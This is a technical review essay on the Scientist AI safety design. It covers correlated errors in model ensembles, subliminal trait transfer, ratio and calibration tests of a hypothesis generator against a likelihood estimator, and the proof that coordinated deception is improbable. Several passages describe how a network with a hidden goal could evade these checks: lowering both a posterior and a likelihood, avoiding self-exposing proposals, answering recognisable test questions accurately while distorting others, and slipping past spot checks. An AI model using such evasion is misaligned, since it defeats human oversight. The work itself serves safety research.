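Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option when each samples from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would reach. A κ of zero means the models agree no more than expected by chance. For example, if two models give the right option an average probability of 0.8 on questions with four options, their expected agreement is 65.3%, made up of 64% on the right option and 1.3% on a wrong one (0.2 × 0.2 / 3). If their observed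 agreement is 75%, κ is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28.

Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, to exclude models trained on one another's outputs. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

Results differ for code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and found that the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. This may be because multiple-choice questions, unlike programming problems, offer a tempting wrong answer, though twelve models are a small sample for establishing a trend. Still, the programs mostly failed on the same tests. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent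 failures would have allowed.

Forecasting is the closest of these tasks to what an inference network does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an outcome that surprises every model shifts all their errors in the same direction. Two ideal Bayesian reasoners with the same evidence would give identical forecasts, so their errors would have a correlation of 1. To find out whether inference networks share mistakes, designers would need to compare the networks' answers with the correct posterior, which a program can calculate for small synthetic problems.

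### How many opinions an ensemble contains

A standard formula converts correlation into a number of independent votes. If n voters have an average pairwise error correlation of ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. With that correlation, no number of extra judges could bring the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

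Average correlation can still understate the chance that every network fails at once. Suppose three networks are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent. If the errors of all three are fully independent, the networks are all wrong together an eighth of the time. But the errors of any two can also be independent when the number of wrong networks is always odd, and then all three are wrong a quarter of the time. If the number is always even, they are never all wrong.

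Real models seem to fail together more often than expected. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Seventeen is a small number, so the true excess is uncertain. The nine judges were all wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independence would give less than one. Some of these may be mistakes in the answer key, but when nobody can check an ensemble's answers, there is no key to compare them with.

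Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two networks each err on 20% of inputs and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both err on 9.8% of inputs. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving both error rates at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%. Improving the networks' accuracy can therefore reduce shared errors more than making their errors less correlated.

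Their measurements support this. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced the rate at which both accepted a false claim only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' internal states, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. If two models each accept both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they share an error. But checking for contradictions misses a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one. Scientist AI trains its Predictor to give consistent probabilities, so this check would probably miss its remaining errors. Consistency makes each network better but removes one of the few easy ways to detect errors that several networks share.

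### Networks that represent the world alike

Networks might share errors for a deeper reason than being trained on the same questions. A network turns each input into a list of numbers called a representation, and inputs it treats as similar get similar lists. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that the representations in different networks are converging on a common statistical model of reality. Part of their evidence is that as image models and text models get larger, things with similar representations in one increasingly have similar representations in the other.

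One way to compare two networks is to list an item's ten nearest neighbours in each and find the fraction that appear on both lists. If the two lists for a photograph of a dog share six neighbours, the overlap is 0.6. For random lists drawn from 1,000 items, it would be about 0.01.

The choice of similarity measure matters a great deal. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only under the nearest-neighbour measure. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) challenge the hypothesis on technical grounds. As *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) summarises their argument, part of the apparent alignment may come from chance correlations, which can become more numerous as networks grow.

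Other critics accept that the networks' representations align but reject the explanation that they are converging to "reality". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that this "reality" is a probability distribution over events, not a representation, so representations couldn't converge to it. The objection matters little for an ensemble, because networks that group things in the same wrong way will make the same mistakes whether or not they are approaching the truth.

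### Why similar representations need not mean similar goals

Networks that differ in their goals can have similar representations. Accurately representing a dangerous project's risks would help a network predict well in training, whether its goal was for the project to go ahead or it had no goal at all. Training therefore makes such networks' representations more similar, but it puts no pressure on a goal that never changes an answer. None of the studies of representation measured goals, so they neither support nor refute the claim that accidental goals differ between training runs.

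Convergence could indirectly make networks' goals more alike. A network can pursue only what it can represent, and some concepts may be especially easy to turn into a goal. If every network trained on expert answers develops a clear concept of what an expert would say, several might end up searching for that instead of the truth. This is speculative, but it would weaken the assumption that accidental goals are scattered at random.

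Convergence could also help auditors. If two networks represent deception in a similar way, a tool that detects it in one might work on the other with little adjustment.

### Traits that networks inherit

Networks can share a goal more directly by inheriting it. Developers often train on much the same public text, start from the same pre-trained model, or train one model on another's outputs. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit that found that shared training text, training on other models' outputs and similar alignment methods make the behaviour of different model families interdependent.

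Training on the same data can be enough to give separate networks the same fault, as the experiment on insecure code showed. Starting from the same weights creates a less obvious risk, which Alex Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning in 2025.

In one experiment, a model with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to name the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Malicious tendencies also passed between models, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

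A short calculation shows why the effect generally requires both models to start from the same weights. Suppose a student network has weights w, and its teacher started from the same w but has since moved a small distance in direction d. On any input, their outputs differ by approximately Jd, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each weight. Training the student to copy the teacher's output, with squared error as the penalty, moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's is

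d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

so a small step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Copying the teacher on numbers can therefore also bring the student closer to it on owls. If the student started from different weights, it would have a different J, and the argument would no longer hold.

Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The student was trained only on images of random noise, to match only the teacher outputs that didn't stand for any digit. It still learned to classify over half of the digits correctly, provided it started from the same weights as the teacher.

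Training one inference network on another's probabilities would closely resemble this experiment. Starting the two networks from different weights should block most of this hidden transmission, but it wouldn't help if the teacher's probabilities were themselves wrong, because any student that copied them well would learn the same errors. Shared weights are also a danger when one network both proposes hypotheses and scores them.

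### Ways to make networks differ

The evidence supports only a rough ranking because most studies compare finished models that differ in many ways at once. The table lists the best-measured options first.

| What differs | Measured effect | Likely cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 7.6 points less agreement on shared errors (Kim and colleagues) | Depends on how good the alternative is |
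| Developer | 6.6 points less on one leaderboard and 2.2 on another (Kim and colleagues) | Depends on how good the other developer's network is |
| Random seed and data order | Little on familiar questions, sometimes a lot on unfamiliar ones | Almost none |
| Training data | No separate measurement | High if each network gets less data |
| Training objective | No separate measurement | Low if the objectives have the same best solution |

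By the same regression, two models of average accuracy that share neither architecture nor developer would still choose the same wrong option about 40% of the time, compared with 13% by chance, so these two factors matter less than their figures suggest. Goel and colleagues also found signs that switching to Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, may not make errors much more diverse.

Results also vary on whether models from the same family share more errors. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, errors had a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between same-family and different-family models on estimation problems. The average correlation between models was 0.591, so 30 answers from different models were equivalent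 to about 1.65 independent ones.

The main evidence on the effects of seed and data order is the earlier experiment with 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT. The copies diverged on unfamiliar sentences, which is encouraging because hidden goals would probably appear on unfamiliar queries. But changing the seed can't remove a fault that every copy learns from the data.

Training each network on separate data would address the cause of that problem, but it would make the networks less accurate. If five networks each received a fifth of the data, the typical error in estimating a simple average would be about 2.2 times as large (√5). Designers could instead give every network most of the data and withhold a different part from each, such as one source of expert judgements. A hidden goal that came from a single source would then be missing from one network. If any network's objection blocks an action,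 one network without the hidden goal might be enough.

Varying the training objective looks easy for Scientist AI, because different objectives can all have the correct posterior as their best solution. Training might take a different path under each objective and so produce different accidental goals, but nobody has tested this.

Making a group more diverse by adding weaker models often reduces its performance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, five programs from a single model captured only 24% of the possible gain from voting, yet their reliability was 0.94, compared with 0.91 for mixed groups. The single-model groups were presumably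 more reliable because the strongest models supplied many of the programs that passed the initial tests.

Choosing networks carefully can avoid some of this loss. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much better a compression program shortened two models' answers together than separately, adjusting for their length and mix of characters. Answers with a similar structure compress better together. Groups of five models chosen to be dissimilar by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than other groups of equal ability. The method needs long written answers, so designers couldn't apply it directly to networks that output only a probability. They could instead compare the networks' errors on synthetic questions with known posteriors, though this would not reveal a goal that had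 no effect on the networks' answers to those questions.

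## Checking a hypothesis generator against a likelihood estimator

Networks trained for the same task can share an error, so designers might prefer to compare two components that do different jobs. One is a hypothesis generator, which gives each hypothesis a posterior probability, and the other is a likelihood estimator. Bayes' rule links their outputs, so ordinary code can test one against the other.

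### The same number for every hypothesis

For a hypothesis h and data D, Bayes' rule is

P(h | D) = P(h) × P(D | h) / P(D)

Swapping the posterior with P(D) gives

P(D) = P(h) × P(D | h) / P(h | D)

By Bayes' rule, prior times likelihood divided by posterior equals the probability of the data, called the evidence. The evidence does not depend on the hypothesis, so this ratio must be the same for every hypothesis. Exact inference is intractable because it requires computing the evidence, but the test doesn't need its value. The scaffold only has to substitute the generator's probability for the posterior, compute the ratio for several hypotheses, and check whether the ratios agree.

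Suppose a pump failed for one of three possible reasons, with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and likelihoods of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, which add up to 0.045, so the correct posterior is about 0.22, 0.33 and 0.44. If a generator outputs 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25 instead, dividing each product by the corresponding output gives ratios of 0.033, 0.033 and 0.080. The ratios would all be equal if the generator were correct. The higher third ratio shows that the generator gives the third hypothesis too little probability relative to the others.

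Suppose that the generator never proposes the third hypothesis and outputs 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The first two ratios are both 0.025, and there is no third ratio to compare them with. The generator passes the check, although 44% of the posterior is missing. If restarting the pump would hurt someone only under the third hypothesis, the estimated risk drops from 44% to zero.

Statisticians call these ratios importance weights, and they can correct a generator as well as test it. Multiplying 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25 by their weights gives back the products 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, and dividing by their sum gives the correct posterior. The weights also show how many of the generator's n samples are really useful. The effective sample size is

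n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where w is the weight of each sample. If all the weights are equal, n_eff is n. If one sample has almost all the weight, n_eff is close to 1. The efficiency is n_eff / n, and the table gives its long-run value for five generators.

| Generator's probabilities | Ratios | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22, 0.33, 0.44 (correct) | 0.045, 0.045, 0.045 | 100% |
| 0.30, 0.45, 0.25 | 0.033, 0.033, 0.080 | 83% |
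| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 (the prior) | 0.020, 0.050, 0.100 | 69% |
| 0.396, 0.594, 0.010 | 0.025, 0.025, 2.000 | 5% |
| 0.40, 0.60, 0 | 0.025, 0.025, none | 100% |

The generator that leaves out the third hypothesis gets a perfect score. The one that gives it a 1% probability scores 5% if that hypothesis appears among the samples. In 37% of runs, all 100 samples would miss it, and this generator would also get a perfect score.

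### Finding a hypothesis that the generator never proposes

Someone or something else has to supply the missing hypothesis. Once it is supplied, the test is decisive, because dividing 0.020 by a probability of zero gives an infinite ratio. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare training a theory generator to searching for every mountain in the world blind, with only an altimeter. They suggest giving the system all existing human theories to evaluate. It could then miss a better theory only if no one had already proposed it.

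Comparing the average weight of the samples, which estimates the evidence, with a separate estimate of the evidence can also reveal an omitted hypothesis. For the generator that skips the third hypothesis, the average weight is 0.025 instead of 0.045.

Another method, simulation-based calibration, uses invented cases with known answers. A program draws a hypothesis from the prior, generates data from it and runs the generator on the data to get a posterior. Over many cases, hypotheses to which the generator assigns a probability of 30% should turn out to be true 30% of the time. In 1,000 cases, about 200 would come from the third hypothesis, so a generator that never proposed it would fail badly.

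A generator can pass the calibration test by ignoring the data and always returning the prior. It would give the first hypothesis a probability of 50%, and that hypothesis would be true in half the cases. The ratio test easily detects this, as the table shows, so it makes sense to use both tests. But calibration is an average over many cases, so it could miss a generator that omits a hypothesis only for one unusual set of data. Neither test can find a theory that nobody has thought of, since no program can simulate it.

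### Training on the identity

Designers can also train a generator to make the ratios equal. This is how GFlowNets learn to produce hypotheses in proportion to a score. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, introduced a training loss that, for a hypothesis written one word at a time, is

loss = (log [Z × q(h) / R(h)])²

Here q(h) is the probability that the generator writes h, R(h) is the prior times the likelihood, and Z is a single number that the system learns along with the generator. The loss is zero for every hypothesis only if R(h) / q(h) always equals Z, which makes Z the evidence. Objects such as molecules, which a generator can build in several orders, need an extra factor. With Z at 0.045, the generator that gives the three hypotheses probabilities of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25 has a loss of 0.33 on the third hypothesis and 0.09 on each of the others. Training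 would raise the third probability and lower the other two.

Whitammer and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero on every possible sequence of steps, the generator samples exactly in proportion to R. Training therefore has to give every sequence some chance of being tried. In practice, the sequences usually come from the generator itself or from a more random version of it. If a generator trained only on its own proposals and never proposed the third hypothesis, it could set Z to 0.025 and have zero loss on everything it proposed, so training would not correct the error.

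*VarGrad* (Richter, Boustati and colleagues, 2020) defines a related loss that avoids learning Z. This log-variance loss is the variance of the log-ratio between the exact posterior and the approximation. The unknown evidence adds the same constant to every log-ratio, so it doesn't affect the variance. In the pump example, the loss is about 0.14 for the generator that underrates the third hypothesis and zero for the one that omits it.

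In *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Schmitt, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) add a penalty of this kind, the self-consistency loss, to ordinary training on simulated data. Their proof requires the tested hypotheses to cover everything the true posterior covers. To save computation, they draw the hypotheses from the network's current posterior. This posterior is very poor early in training, so they recommend starting the penalty at zero and increasing it gradually.

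The ordinary part of the training helps prevent omissions. For each simulated case, it penalizes the network by −log q(h), where h is the hypothesis that produced the case. A fifth of the pump cases come from the third hypothesis, so giving it a probability of zero would make the penalty infinite. Networks trained this way tend to spread their probability too widely, which wastes samples but rarely omits a hypothesis.

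The self-consistency loss can be computed without the right answer, so it can also be used on real data. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, tested this on a problem with ten unknown quantities. The simulated training data were centred on zero, and a network trained only on them failed completely when new data were centred on 2 or more. Adding the loss made its posterior almost perfect even on those data. Four unlabelled observations were enough for a clear improvement, whereas the ordinary training used 1,024 simulated examples. In a model of air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States, the network trained with the loss agreed closely with a slow, trusted method for all but one country.

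In both cases the likelihood was a known formula. When Mishra and colleagues had a second network estimate the likelihood in the ten-quantity problem, the loss still helped, but the errors were larger.

### Checking a network against the physics of black holes

Astronomers already use the ratio test on real data. When two black holes merge, they send out gravitational waves, which detectors on Earth record as a faint signal buried in noise. Astronomers use this recording to infer 15 quantities, including the black holes' masses, spins and distance. In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) used a network called DINGO to propose values for these quantities. For each proposal, ordinary code then simulated the signal such a merger would produce, calculated the likelihood of the recorded data and gave the proposal a weight.

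They analysed 42 mergers with 100,000 proposals each. The median merger gave roughly 10,900 effective samples with one model of the waves and 4,400 with another, or efficiencies of 10.9% and 4.4%. Standard methods are often about a hundred times less efficient. For GW151012, a signal from October 2015, reweighting cut the average difference between the network's answer and that of a trusted slow method by a factor of about 13.

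The weights also revealed that DINGO often failed to learn the phase of the wave and returned the prior for it, a kind of failure that calibration checks can miss. This had little effect on the estimates of other quantities but greatly reduced the efficiency, so Dax and colleagues inferred the phase from the likelihood instead.

Low efficiency was also a sign of bad data. A stretch of recording with a burst of noise and no signal had an efficiency of about 0.001%. In another test, Dax and colleagues altered random noise until the network gave almost the same posterior as it did for GW150914, a real merger. With the same network, the efficiency was 0.006% for the forged data and 1.48% for the real data. The likelihood calculation exposed the forgery because it does not use the network.

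They also checked whether DINGO had missed parts of the posterior. For GW151012, their estimate of the log evidence was 0.15 lower than that of a conventional sampling program. This could have been chance, but it would also happen if DINGO had missed about 14% of the posterior. They therefore took about a million samples from the conventional program, reweighted them in the same way and got an estimate within 0.01 of DINGO's. They note that the two estimates are not fully independent, but using a second source of hypotheses is still a practical way to look for an omission.

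Later projects use the same method. *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers* (2025) reports a median efficiency of 4.2% on 48 real events for a network that can handle different combinations of detectors and 11% when it uses only the two LIGO detectors. *Fast and accurate parameter estimation of high-redshift sources with the Einstein Telescope* (2025) adds a calibration test on 1,000 simulated mergers for a planned detector and reports an efficiency of about 16% on one event. *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) extends the method to 21 quantities, including possible deviations from Einstein's theory.

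The test works so well here because the likelihood is known. It comes from a physical model of the waves and a statistical model of the detector noise, so errors in the network's training can't affect it. But reweighting can't correct errors in those models. Dax and colleagues suspect that neither of their wave models describes one of the low-scoring events well. If they are right, even perfect reweighting would give a posterior based on an inaccurate wave model for that event.

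### Where Scientist AI would get its likelihoods

Most questions for Scientist AI have no formula for the likelihood. For example, nobody can write down the probability of a diplomat's letter given a theory about the diplomat's intentions. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest that the inference machine may estimate the likelihoods itself. Most theories leave many facts unstated, and the inference machine's job is to average over those facts.

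The generator's theories supply synthetic data for training the inference machine, and the inference machine's likelihoods determine which theories the generator favours. If the generator never produces a certain kind of theory, the inference machine gets no synthetic training data for it and may estimate its likelihood poorly when someone else proposes it.

The ratio test is much weaker when both the generator and the estimator are learned. Mishra and colleagues point out that a generator that always returns the prior will pass if the estimator gives every hypothesis the same likelihood. In the pump example, an estimator that always returned 0.05 would make all three ratios 0.05. The generator would also pass the calibration test, even though neither it nor the estimator uses the data.

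A false likelihood can also hide a particular hypothesis. The generator that outputs 0.396, 0.594 and 0.010 fails the test because its third ratio is 2. If the estimator gave the third likelihood as 0.0013 instead of 0.10, all three ratios would be 0.025. False likelihoods can make the ratios agree for any set of generator probabilities.

Designers can test the likelihood estimator separately from the hypothesis generator. The probabilities that a hypothesis gives to all possible data must add up to one, so an estimator that gives too little probability to some data has to give too much to other data. A program could simulate data from the hypothesis and check how well the estimator predicts them. This works for a hypothesis written as code or equations. For a theory in ordinary language, another network would have to simulate the data, and designers would then have to test that network too.

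The 2026 design gives the proposer less power. Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer "not an independent source of truth", because proposing a statement doesn't make it more probable. Omitting a statement is also less harmful than in the pump example. The system's average includes cases where the proposed statements are false, and the Predictor still has to assess the question directly in those cases. The third cause of the pump failure would not automatically be given zero probability, but the Predictor would have to account for it without a prompt.

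However, the Predictor now supplies the prior, the likelihood and the posterior. It can verify the Explainer's statements, as the 2026 paper says, but the ratio test then only compares the Predictor with itself. The test would catch careless or inconsistent estimates, but not a hidden optimizer that lowered the posterior and the likelihood of the same dangerous hypothesis together. If designers also built the Explainer from the Predictor's weights, the optimizer might avoid proposing the statements most likely to expose it.

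A partly independent check is still possible because some questions have known likelihoods, such as those about games of chance, well-understood physical systems and the output of programs. Designers could mix these into the Predictor's queries and compare its answers with exact calculations. The comparison would be good evidence of the Predictor's accuracy on those subjects, but weaker evidence of its accuracy on diplomacy, and a network that could recognise the test questions might answer them accurately and distort its other answers. For questions without known likelihoods, the best available estimator may be a network from a separate training run, though the two networks could share errors.

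### Coherent answers and true ones

You can test whether probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, without knowing the right answers. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr used this kind of test to look for mistakes in systems whose answers people can't easily judge. They found that GPT-4 sometimes forecast that a sports record would get worse over time, although a record can only stay the same or improve. A strong chess program gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions. Both systems are now old, but the chess result shows that superhuman performance doesn't guarantee coherence.

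*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures incoherence by how much a trader could gain from it. Suppose an AI gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening. A trader could sell it two tickets, one for 60p that pays £1 if the event happens, and one for 50p that pays £1 if it doesn't. The trader collects £1.10, pays out £1 and keeps 10p whatever happens.

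The same paper uses this idea to repair forecasts. If the forecasts are 60% for an event and 50% for its opposite, replacing them with about 55% and 45% gives a better total score under a logarithmic scoring rule, whether or not the event occurs. One repair may not be enough, though, because repairing the forecast for the opposite event requires a forecast for the opposite of the opposite, and a language model may give a different probability for that than for the original event.

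Bengio and colleagues propose tests that could show whether Scientist AI's Predictor confuses claims with facts. The Predictor should distinguish "the drug is safe" from "the manufacturer said that the drug is safe", despite their similar wording. Its probabilities should stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates a question, and they should respect contradictions and logical consequences.

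Coherent answers can still be false. If the real chance of an accident is 20%, a forecast of 1% for an accident and 99% for no accident passes the trader's test, while a forecast of 21% and 80% fails it, even though the second forecast is far more useful. In an ordinary model, incoherence is often a sign of carelessness, so coherence may be a reasonable guide to accuracy. That reasoning doesn't extend to a model with a hidden goal, which could carefully give coherent answers that it knows are wrong.

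### The price of a separate estimator

In the gravitational-wave work, the network usually produces its first samples in less than a minute. The full analysis, including the check, usually takes less than an hour with the faster wave model and about ten hours with the slower one, using a graphics processor and 64 processor cores. At ten hours, checking the answer takes at least 600 times as long as producing it. Dax and colleagues consider this worthwhile because conventional methods would need several months per merger with the slower model. Simulating waves takes most of the time, and more processors would shorten the analysis because each proposal is independent.

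A learned estimator needs its own training run, and it must be capable enough to work with the theories it evaluates. A small estimator may underestimate the likelihoods of theories that are hard to calculate with, such as a quantum theory of a large molecule. Suppose it gave the third pump hypothesis a likelihood of 0.05 instead of 0.10. A correct generator's ratio for that hypothesis would then be 0.0225, compared with 0.045 for the others, so the generator would seem to overrate the third hypothesis. The test shows that the generator and the estimator disagree, but not which is wrong.

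Small errors also add up when there is a lot of data. The likelihood of 1,000 independent records is the product of 1,000 probabilities, so their logarithms add. If the estimator's error in each logarithm is typically 0.01 and the errors are random, the total error is about 0.3, which changes the ratio by a factor of about 1.4. If all the errors have the same sign, the total is 10, which changes the ratio by a factor of about 22,000. With errors like these, designers would have to accept large differences between the ratios, which would leave a hidden agent more room to distort them.

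Spot checks could make it practical to use an estimator that needs much more computation than the answers it checks. If it needs 100 times as much, running it on a random 1% of queries only doubles the total computation. If a network distorted 100 answers, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them was checked. But if one false answer were enough to do the harm, spot checks would miss it 99% of the time, so a guardrail would need to run the full check on every decision that could lead to a catastrophe.

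## The argument that coordinated deception is improbable

Bengio and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that training would almost never produce a dangerous network, so their argument does not rely on checks to catch one. They reason that serious harm would require many false answers that fit together, that networks giving such answers are extremely rare, and that nothing in the training favours them.

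In an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) illustrated this rarity with the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good at each turn and a player needs about 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 0.01^100, or 10^-200. Selecting a winning strategy therefore takes about 664 bits of information. A predictor that biased its answers to gain power would need similar precision.

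Winning strategies are rare among all possible Go strategies, but Go programs regularly find them because training rewards winning. The rarity of coordinated deception is therefore reassuring only if training gives the network no comparable signal favoring it.

### Training that ignores consequences

In consequence-invariant training, the objective, the rule for updating the weights and the choice among saved versions must never favour a network because of the effects of its answers, whether real or predicted. For example, developers could not train a network in a simulation that rewarded it for making future traffic easier to forecast.

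The network still learns to predict consequences. Its training can include questions such as how likely a bank run is if a forecast is published, as long as the score measures only how far the network's answer is from the posterior.

A less obvious leak is possible inside the training objective. A network might reduce its loss on questions about the future by changing its explanation of the past. Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the objective in two:

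J = J_past(Q_past) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

Q_past is the network's account of the data and their causes, and Q_future is its predictions. The stop-gradient operator (sg) lets the second term use Q_past without altering it. Bengio and colleagues have not yet shown that this satisfies their formal definition of consequence-invariance.

### Reshuffling the future

The formal definition imagines possible futures changing places. Take a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow. Swap heads and tails in every possible future, along with everything that follows from them, and leave the past alone. A predictor with no stake in the outcome should give the same answer to a question and to its relabelled version:

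Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

where σ is the shuffle. This must hold for every shuffle that preserves both the past and the prior probabilities. A training process is consequence-invariant if relabelling the network before an update simply relabels the possible results, without changing their probabilities.

The exact posterior meets the condition because it depends only on the prior and the data, and the shuffle changes neither. A training objective with a bonus for heads does not meet it, because it would favour a different network after the swap.

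The condition does not constrain the outcome when the past already determines it and, as the random-walk example showed, it permits steering towards a target that the shuffle leaves unchanged. It protects against a harmful event only if some shuffle turns that event into a different, equally likely one that a query can describe. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. "An AI escapes human oversight" has no obvious counterpart of this kind. Other sets of futures have the same total probability, but most are arbitrary collections that no short question could describe.

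A real network would probably break the strict condition. The words "heads" and "tails" appear in different sentences, so an update on unrelated text could shift the answers about one more than those about the other. Bengio and colleagues accept that the condition is hard to test from outside and may need relaxing. Their theorem doesn't formally depend on the condition, but they rely partly on it to justify one of the theorem's assumptions.

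### The guardrail rule and the definition of danger

Before the scaffold releases an answer q, the guardrail asks the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm H in two cases:

added risk = logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(withhold))

Here c is the context and "logit" means the log-odds. The scaffold withholds the answer if the added risk is at least α.

With α = 0.7, which corresponds to roughly doubling the odds, the scaffold would withhold an answer that raised a risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, because the log-odds would rise by 2.3. It would release an answer that raised a risk from 40% to 41%, a log-odds increase of only 0.04, even though the released answer adds one percentage point of risk, 11 times as much as the withheld answer. Designers who care about this could also limit the absolute increase in risk.

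The rule assumes that withholding is the safe choice, which is false for a flood warning. It also needs accurate answers to the "do" questions. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes ensuring their accuracy as an open problem.

The definition of a dangerous Predictor uses the same scale, but it covers the whole deployment and takes its probabilities from the exact posterior P:

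a(Q) = logit P(H | do(deploy Q with its guardrail)) − logit P(H | do(never answer))

Q is dangerous if a(Q) exceeds A_safe, a limit that people choose. If the harm has a 1% chance when the system never answers, a limit of 0.1 allows that chance to rise to about 1.1%.

This definition treats a network with a hidden aim and a network with unlucky errors alike, so people can apply it without detecting intent. But the posterior can be wrong about the world. If the training data contain no sign of a hazard, a network can count as safe and still cause harm.

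### The theorem and its proof

Bengio and colleagues sort networks into loss bands, narrow ranges of overall distance from the posterior. They then define two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band, among networks with random initial weights.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times more common training makes dangerous networks within any band.

The theorem states that at every step of training,

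P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

For example, if R_shell is one in a trillion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous network is at most one in a billion.

The proof is short. Let ν(B) be the probability that the network is in band B at that step. Within B, the dangerous fraction is at most C_bad times what it was among random networks, and therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. Averaging over the bands gives

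Σ ν(B) × ν(dangerous | B) ≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ ν(B) = C_bad × R_shell

because the probabilities of the bands add up to one.

The algebra is correct, but whether the bound is useful depends on the values of R_shell and C_bad. If R_shell were one in a trillion and training always produced a dangerous network, C_bad would have to be at least a trillion. The bound would then be at least one, so it would rule out nothing.

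R_shell is also hard to measure. For a band of good predictors, it is the share of equally accurate random networks that are dangerous. Nobody could collect a sample of these networks by drawing random weights, because almost none would predict well enough. For example, the chance of guessing all 1,000 answers correctly on a yes-or-no test is about 10^-301.

A weaker result in the same paper does not require C_bad to be small. With unlimited computation, the trained network approaches the posterior, so deploying it becomes as safe as deploying the posterior. This result assumes that the posterior's deployment stays within A_safe, and it does not guarantee that a network is safe at any finite stage of training.

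### Random errors in 10,000 dimensions

The argument that R_shell is small is geometric. A network's errors can be represented as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. In the simplest case, all the networks in a band are equally far from the posterior and their arrows point in random directions, so the tips are spread evenly over a sphere. A network is dangerous if an unusually large share of its squared error falls on the questions relevant to harm.

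With d dimensions, m of them relevant to harm, the average share is m/d. For any larger share v, the paper proves that

P(share ≥ v) ≤ exp(−(d/2) × D)

D = v ln(v / (m/d)) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v) / (1 − m/d))

Take 10,000 dimensions, 100 of them relevant to harm, and suppose that danger requires a 5% share. The average share is 1%, and

D = 0.05 × ln 5 + 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.99) ≈ 0.0413

Multiplying by 5,000 gives about 206.5, so the dangerous fraction is below e^-206, or less than one in 10^89.

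To cancel this, training would have to make dangerous networks about e^206 times more common, which amounts to supplying 298 bits of information about where they are. Ordinary training can supply more information than that, since training a network to answer 1,000 evenly balanced yes-or-no questions correctly supplies 1,000 bits. The safety argument therefore holds only if nearly all the information from training is unrelated to danger.

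The margin is only about three bits for each of the 100 harm-relevant dimensions. Bengio and colleagues expect the accidental enrichment to depend on the number of harm-relevant dimensions, not on the total number of dimensions, which they expect to be astronomically larger. If there were a million dimensions, with 100 of them still relevant to harm and a 5% share required, the exponent would be about 131,000 instead of 206.

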